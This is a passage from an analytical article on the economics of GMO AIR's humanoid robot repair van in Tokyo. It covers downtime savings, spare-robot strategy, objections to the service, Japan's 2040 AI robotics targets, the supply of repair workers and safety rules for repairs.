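The van and the replacement robot together save the customer about 31 days a year. A replacement sent by courier would save about 30 of those days. Engineers who came without a replacement would save about 15, and only if they repaired half the robots on the spot.

At 100,000 yen a day, a replacement sent by courier saves up to 1.9 million yen of rental income per failure. A standard G1 costs about 2.2 million yen, so a spare could nearly pay for itself the first time GMO AIR lends it out, if the customer would have hired the broken robot every day. If the customer needed it only one day in three, the spare would still pay for itself after four failures, or about three months in a fleet of ten.

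Bringing the replacement by van instead of courier saves one more day, worth at most 100,000 yen. Under the cost assumptions above, a van with its own full-time engineers would therefore need about 113 robots at customers' sites to cover its costs. If long rentals brought in only 50,000 yen a day, it would need about 226. Counting the courier's fee would lower both numbers a little.

Faster repairs also reduce the number of replacement robots GMO AIR must own. In a fleet of 100 with 14 failures a month, about 10 replacements would be out at any time if each repair took 21 days. If the Shibuya lab did every repair in five days, the average would fall to 2.3, and if engineers repaired half the robots at customers' sites, to 1.2. Most of that reduction comes from having a workshop and spare parts in Tokyo, and an engineer in an ordinary car could provide much of the rest.

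The van is easiest to justify at short events. A company that hires a humanoid for a one-day trade fair gets nothing from a replacement that arrives two days later, and may have spent far more on its stand than on the robot. The van could save the booking if it arrived within an hour or two. GMO AIR could also protect such an event by sending a spare robot with the first.

### Objections to the service

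#### Too few humanoids

Riccio argues that a service like this needs enough robots in one area to justify keeping a van on the road. Riccio says only tens of humanoids are in operation in Europe, and expects it to take three to six years there. Europe would also need spare parts that don't all come from one Asian supplier, and trained technicians, who can only gain experience once there are robots to repair.

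Japan has the same problem for now. GMO has publicly reported only ten humanoids in its lab in April and two in the Haneda trial. At Takizawa's rate, those 12 would be damaged about 1.7 times a month in total, and most of them would already be in the same building as the engineers.

According to IT之家, GMO AIR believes humanoids cannot really enter society without a complete maintenance system. This is a reasonable argument for having engineers, parts and replacement robots ready before customers sign up, because a customer may refuse to rely on a robot that nobody nearby can repair. It does less to justify a special van, which GMO AIR could have added in a few months once it had enough call-outs. The company has at least limited its risk by starting with one van.

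Tokyo is also a better place to try this than most. Many of Japan's large companies have their headquarters there, so even a fairly small number of robots could be close together. A hundred humanoids within 15 km of Shibuya would be much easier for one van to serve than a hundred spread across the country.

#### Software faults

Takizawa's figure is for damaged parts, so Riccio's objection that most faults are in software doesn't reduce the number of call-outs calculated from it. Software faults would be additional.

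Software faults also cause little downtime if engineers can fix them quickly. Suppose a robot has nine software faults for every damaged part, and each takes half an hour to fix remotely. At 0.14 damage events a month, the robot loses about 38 minutes a month to software faults. If each damaged part puts it out of service for 21 days, it loses about 71 hours a month to hardware damage, which would be 99 per cent of its downtime.

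The objection is stronger when a software fault is hard to find. If an engineer changes a working actuator on site and then discovers that an update caused the problem, the trip has been wasted. A replacement robot would at least let the customer carry on in the meantime.

#### A spare at the customer's site

A customer could instead keep a spare robot on site, which would be working within an hour without a visit from the van. Spread over three years, the price of a standard G1 is about 730,000 yen a year, excluding storage and upkeep. Compared with waiting a day for the van, the spare prevents about 1.7 days of downtime a year for each working robot, worth up to 170,000 yen at the advertised rental price. A spare is therefore worth buying for a site with five or more robots, but not for a site with one. A site would need more robots to justify a spare G1 EDU, which is more expensive.

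Most of GMO AIR's customers probably hire one or two robots, and for them sharing spare robots is much cheaper. Twenty customers with one robot each would need 20 spares if every site kept its own, but if GMO AIR kept them in Shibuya, about five would be enough to have one free 95 per cent of the time, even if repairs took three weeks.

Large sites should probably keep their own spare robot. If JAL Ground Service ended up using ten humanoids at Haneda, for example, it could keep a spare inside the restricted area, already loaded with the airport's programs. The van would then be useful for collecting the broken robot, which is not urgent.

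#### Publicity

GMO clearly wanted the van to attract attention. Japan Today's *Robot performers* has a photograph of humanoids performing at a GMO press conference in Tokyo on a Tuesday, apparently the unveiling on 8 September. The designer, the purple lights and the word "ambulance" also helped more with press coverage than they can with repairing robots.

Publicity can still be a sensible reason to spend the money. The van's assumed cost of 3 million yen a year equals 30 days of rental at the advertised price, so one long-term customer who came to GMO AIR after seeing the van in the news could cover it, even if the van were hardly ever used for repairs. GMO AIR could show that the van also works as a repair service by publishing the number of call-outs, the time each customer waited, and the share of robots that the engineers repaired on site.

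### The robots Japan expects to have

The case for a larger service depends on how many humanoids Japan will use. The biggest official numbers cover robots of all kinds. The Cabinet Secretariat's (内閣官房) *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, a summary of policies under the government's 2026 AI robotics strategy, sets a target of about 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040, working in 18 fields from manufacturing and care to farming and defence. The government also hopes that Japan will win more than 30 per cent of the world market and earn 20 trillion yen from it in 2040.

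An accompanying document, *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ*, gives targets for individual fields. An inter-ministry council issued this roadmap in March 2026 and revised it in May. Its totals assume the government can make full use of the policy resources it needs, so they are goals rather than forecasts of what customers will buy.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 10 in GMO's lab, April 2026 | Humanoids |
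| 2 in the Haneda trial | Humanoids |
| 160,000 in manufacturing by 2030, and 2.21 million by 2040 | AI robots of all kinds |
| 80,000 in logistics by 2030, and 1.6 million by 2040 | AI robots of all kinds |
| About 10 million in all 18 fields by 2040 | AI robots of all kinds |
| 11 million short by 2040 | Workers |

The government's policy summary has no separate target for humanoids. The government wants robots to start with jobs such as inspection, transport, cleaning, loading pallets, welding and painting, many of which don't require a human shape. A wheeled robot can carry goods across a warehouse, and an arm on a stand can weld.

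According to the roadmap, wheeled robots are also already spreading in simple places such as factories with level floors, while legged robots still have trouble planning routes and walking steadily even there. The government doesn't expect robots to start doing delicate finger work, for which a humanoid's hands would be most useful, until about 2030. Unsteady legged robots might each need more repairs from the van, but companies would also have a good reason to buy wheeled robots instead.

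The humanoid share therefore matters more than the 10 million total. If 1 per cent of those robots were humanoids, Japan would have 100,000 of them. At Takizawa's rate, they would be damaged about 14,000 times a month, enough to keep about 340 vans busy at two call-outs a day each. If better designs cut the damage rate to a tenth, about 34 vans would be enough. Manufacturers have a strong reason to make that improvement, so multiplying today's damage rate by a 2040 target does not give a sound forecast of demand.

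#### The missing workers

GMO's original reason for setting up GMO AIR was a labor shortage. In its 2024 announcement, as reported by FX News Group, GMO cited a prediction that Japan would be short of 11 million workers by 2040. GMO did not name the forecaster, but the number matches a 2023 forecast by the Recruit Works Institute, a Japanese employment research body.

The 10 million planned robots wouldn't necessarily make up for the 11 million missing workers, because one robot doesn't replace one worker. A G1 can't work a full shift on one battery and can do only the tasks it has been programmed or trained to do, while a fast welding robot might do the work of several people. The shortage gives employers a reason to try robots, including humanoids, but GMO AIR can't tell from it how many employers will choose a humanoid or pay for a repair service.

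### Who would do the repairs

Repairs also need workers, so a service with many vans would have to recruit from the same shrinking labour force, though the number needed would be manageable. If a skilled worker can repair 30 robots a month, as the Hangzhou repairer Qi estimates, each could look after about 210 humanoids, and 100,000 humanoids would need fewer than 500 repairers. Travel would raise that number considerably, and so would longer repair times if humanoids take longer to fix than robot dogs.

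Much of the work would suit people who already repair other machines. An appliance repairer or a lift mechanic can learn to open a joint, measure a voltage and change an actuator. Diagnosing a walking fault takes someone who understands control software, and that person can work from an office and help several teams a day. A larger service would also need people to order parts, keep track of replacement robots and copy customers' programs onto them.

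Taisuke Ono, chief executive of the Tokyo humanoid start-up Donut Robotics, predicts a whole industry of companies that rent, transport, install, maintain and repair robots, as well as "robot hospitals", in Tokyo Updates' *A Japanese Robotics Startup Looks Ahead to the Humanoid Age*. Ono has an interest in the forecast, since Donut Robotics is developing humanoids for factories. Its current model, cinnamon 1, combines the company's own AI with a body made overseas, so Donut Robotics could face the same trouble with foreign spare parts as GMO AIR.

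Ono expects these jobs to appear when there are about as many robots as people. Japan has more than 120 million people, so even the government's 10 million robots would be less than a tenth of that number. But small versions of the robot hospital already exist in GMO's lab and JD.com's repair centres. They appeared this early because humanoids break often and their owners lose money while waiting for repairs, so a few repair shops can be worthwhile long before robots are widespread.

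The government's roadmap lists a shortage of staff who can install, operate and maintain robots as an obstacle in manufacturing, and relatively high maintenance and system costs as an obstacle in logistics. It proposes practical training at a new robotics centre with mock-ups of real workplaces. The Cabinet Secretariat also lists support for mass-producing motors, gears and sensors in Japan, and for standardising robot components and the connections between them. If humanoid makers adopted common parts, a van could carry fewer spares for more models, but this would help with a G1 only if Unitree adopted them too.

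#### Safety during repairs

Japan's workplace safety rules already cover repairs to industrial robots. Employers must give special training to people who inspect or repair them, and must normally stop the robot before anyone works within its reach. If a running robot could endanger workers, employers must use a fence or similar protection, although robots with motors rated at 80 watts or less are exempt.

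These rules suit an arm bolted to a factory floor better than a humanoid in a showroom. After changing a knee, an engineer has to turn the robot on and stay close enough to catch it if it falls, perhaps with the customer's staff nearby. According to the roadmap, an expert panel is working out what safety measures and skills different jobs with autonomous machines should require, and the government will then consider rules for particular machines, including AI robots. If those rules required a fenced area for testing a repaired humanoid, GMO AIR's engineers would have to bring barriers in the van or take more robots back to Shibuya, which would require more replacement robots.
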